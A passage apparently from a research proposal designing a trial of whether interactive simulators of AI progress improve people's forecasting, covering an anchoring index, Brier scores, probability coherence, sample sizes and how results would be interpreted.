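Answers could range from a few percent to several thousand, and one enormous answer would distort an ordinary average. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), which tests AI systems rather than people, uses a version of the anchoring index that copes with this:

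A = ln(F<sub>high</sub> / F<sub>low</sub>) / ln(S<sub>high</sub> / S<sub>low</sub>)

S and F mean the same as in the earlier index, except that F is now a geometric mean. If the two halves of the group finish at 70 and 140 percent, the index is ln(2)/ln(15), or about 0.26.

The same paper compares informative anchors with irrelevant ones. Making that comparison here would help to separate anchoring from sensible deference. Half of the default group would be told the source of the starting value, and the other half that a computer picked it at random. Both statements can be true. If the index is 0.4 for the first half and 0.1 for the second, people are mostly responding to evidence. If it is 0.3 for both, they are following the number even when they have no reason to trust it.

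### Measuring better reasoning

For the Brier score, participants would give probabilities for events whose outcomes will be known within months. One question might be whether, by June 2027, METR will publish an estimate that an AI company is progressing more than three times as fast as its historical rate.

The second outcome is coherence, which researchers can check without waiting. Let A be that estimate from METR and B be an announcement by the end of 2027 that AI does all of a company's coding. A person's four probabilities should satisfy

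P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(B if not A)

A simulator can be tested by checking whether people's probabilities are coherent. If someone gives A a 40 percent chance, and gives B a 70 percent chance if A happens and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't, they should give B a 40 percent chance overall. An answer of 55 percent is 15 points too high. The questions should appear on separate screens so that people can't make the numbers fit. This test is easy to pass, though, because answering 50 percent to every question is coherent.

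The researchers could test whether people understand their opponents by asking those who expect AI to automate AI research before 2032 to write the case for a later date, and the others to write the case for an earlier one. People who hold the view being defended would grade each essay for fairness without knowing which group its writer was in. If every participant grades two essays, each essay gets two grades. Members of the text group might repeat sentences they had just read, so a second attempt weeks later is a better test than the first.

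Six weeks after the session, everyone would answer again without the simulator. The researchers would repeat all four measures, using new forecasting questions.

### How many people it takes

The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 0.2, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or 392. That is about 400 people in each group and 1,600 in total. A difference half as large would take four times as many.

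A difference of 0.2 is a small but sensible target. The gap in the Swiss quiz was about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a trial of this size would probably have detected it. Brudermann and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Chernikova and colleagues that found large benefits from simulations for learning complex skills in higher education, but twenty minutes on a website will probably have a smaller effect than a university course.

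Each group needs about 400 people who return after six weeks. If 30 percent don't return, the trial has to start with about 570 in each group. With the 32 percent completion rate of the En-ROADS workshops for decision-makers, it would need 1,250 in each. Comparing three pairs of groups requires a stricter significance threshold, which raises the number needed per group from 392 to about 524. Adjusting for scores on the unrelated forecasting questions would cut the 392 to 294 if those scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the final scores.

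Splitting the default group makes its results less precise. If the logarithms of people's answers have a standard deviation of 1, comparing 200 people with 200 can reliably detect an anchoring index as small as about 0.10. Comparing sourced with random starting values takes four groups of 100, and can reliably detect a difference between the two indices only if it is about 0.21 or more.

Adding participants doesn't reduce the luck in how the questions resolve. Suppose certain events happen 60 percent of the time, and text readers give each one a 50 percent chance while simulator users correctly give it 60. The simulator users' Brier score is better by 0.09 when an event happens and worse by 0.11 when it doesn't, so they gain only 0.01 per question on average. Detecting that gain with 80 percent power takes about 750 unrelated questions, however many people answer them. If the events happen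 70 percent of the time and simulator users correctly say 70, it still takes about 165.

Questions about AI progress are also closely related. Participants in an August 2026 trial might have learned to expect steady progress, and METR's surprising estimate in November would then have worsened their scores on many questions at once. The researchers should therefore spread a large pool of questions across the participants and repeat the trial in different years. A single round of Brier scores would be weak evidence for either side unless the difference was very large.

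### Which results would favour each side

The researchers should write down in advance how they will read the results. The table gives some patterns that could appear after six weeks:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Both simulator groups forecast better and more coherently than the static and text groups, and random starting values have an index near 0 | Strong support for simulators |
| Random starting values still have an index of 0.25 or more, and the default group forecasts no better than the text group | Strong support for the worry that users absorb the builders' numbers |
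| The own-estimate group does best, and the default group only matches the static group | Asking first helps, but moving the controls may not |
| The simulator groups describe opponents more fairly but forecast no better | Simulators help discussion rather than prediction |
| All four groups do about equally well | Text is enough, and it costs least |

If the index is large only when the starting values are sourced, that would not count against simulators, because people may be right to trust the source. The static group provides another check because its members also saw a starting value. If they finish as close to it as the people who moved the sliders, seeing the number produces the effect, and replacing the sliders with another kind of control won't help.

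If two groups of 400 have the same average, the true difference could still be up to about 0.14 standard deviations in either direction. A benefit that small might be worth having on a site with a million visitors, but it probably wouldn't justify a workshop that takes up a minister's afternoon.

If the own-estimate group does best, the researchers can't tell from the four groups whether its members gained from predicting alone or also needed to move the controls. Testing this would require a fifth group of about 400 people who enter their estimates and then watch a recording.
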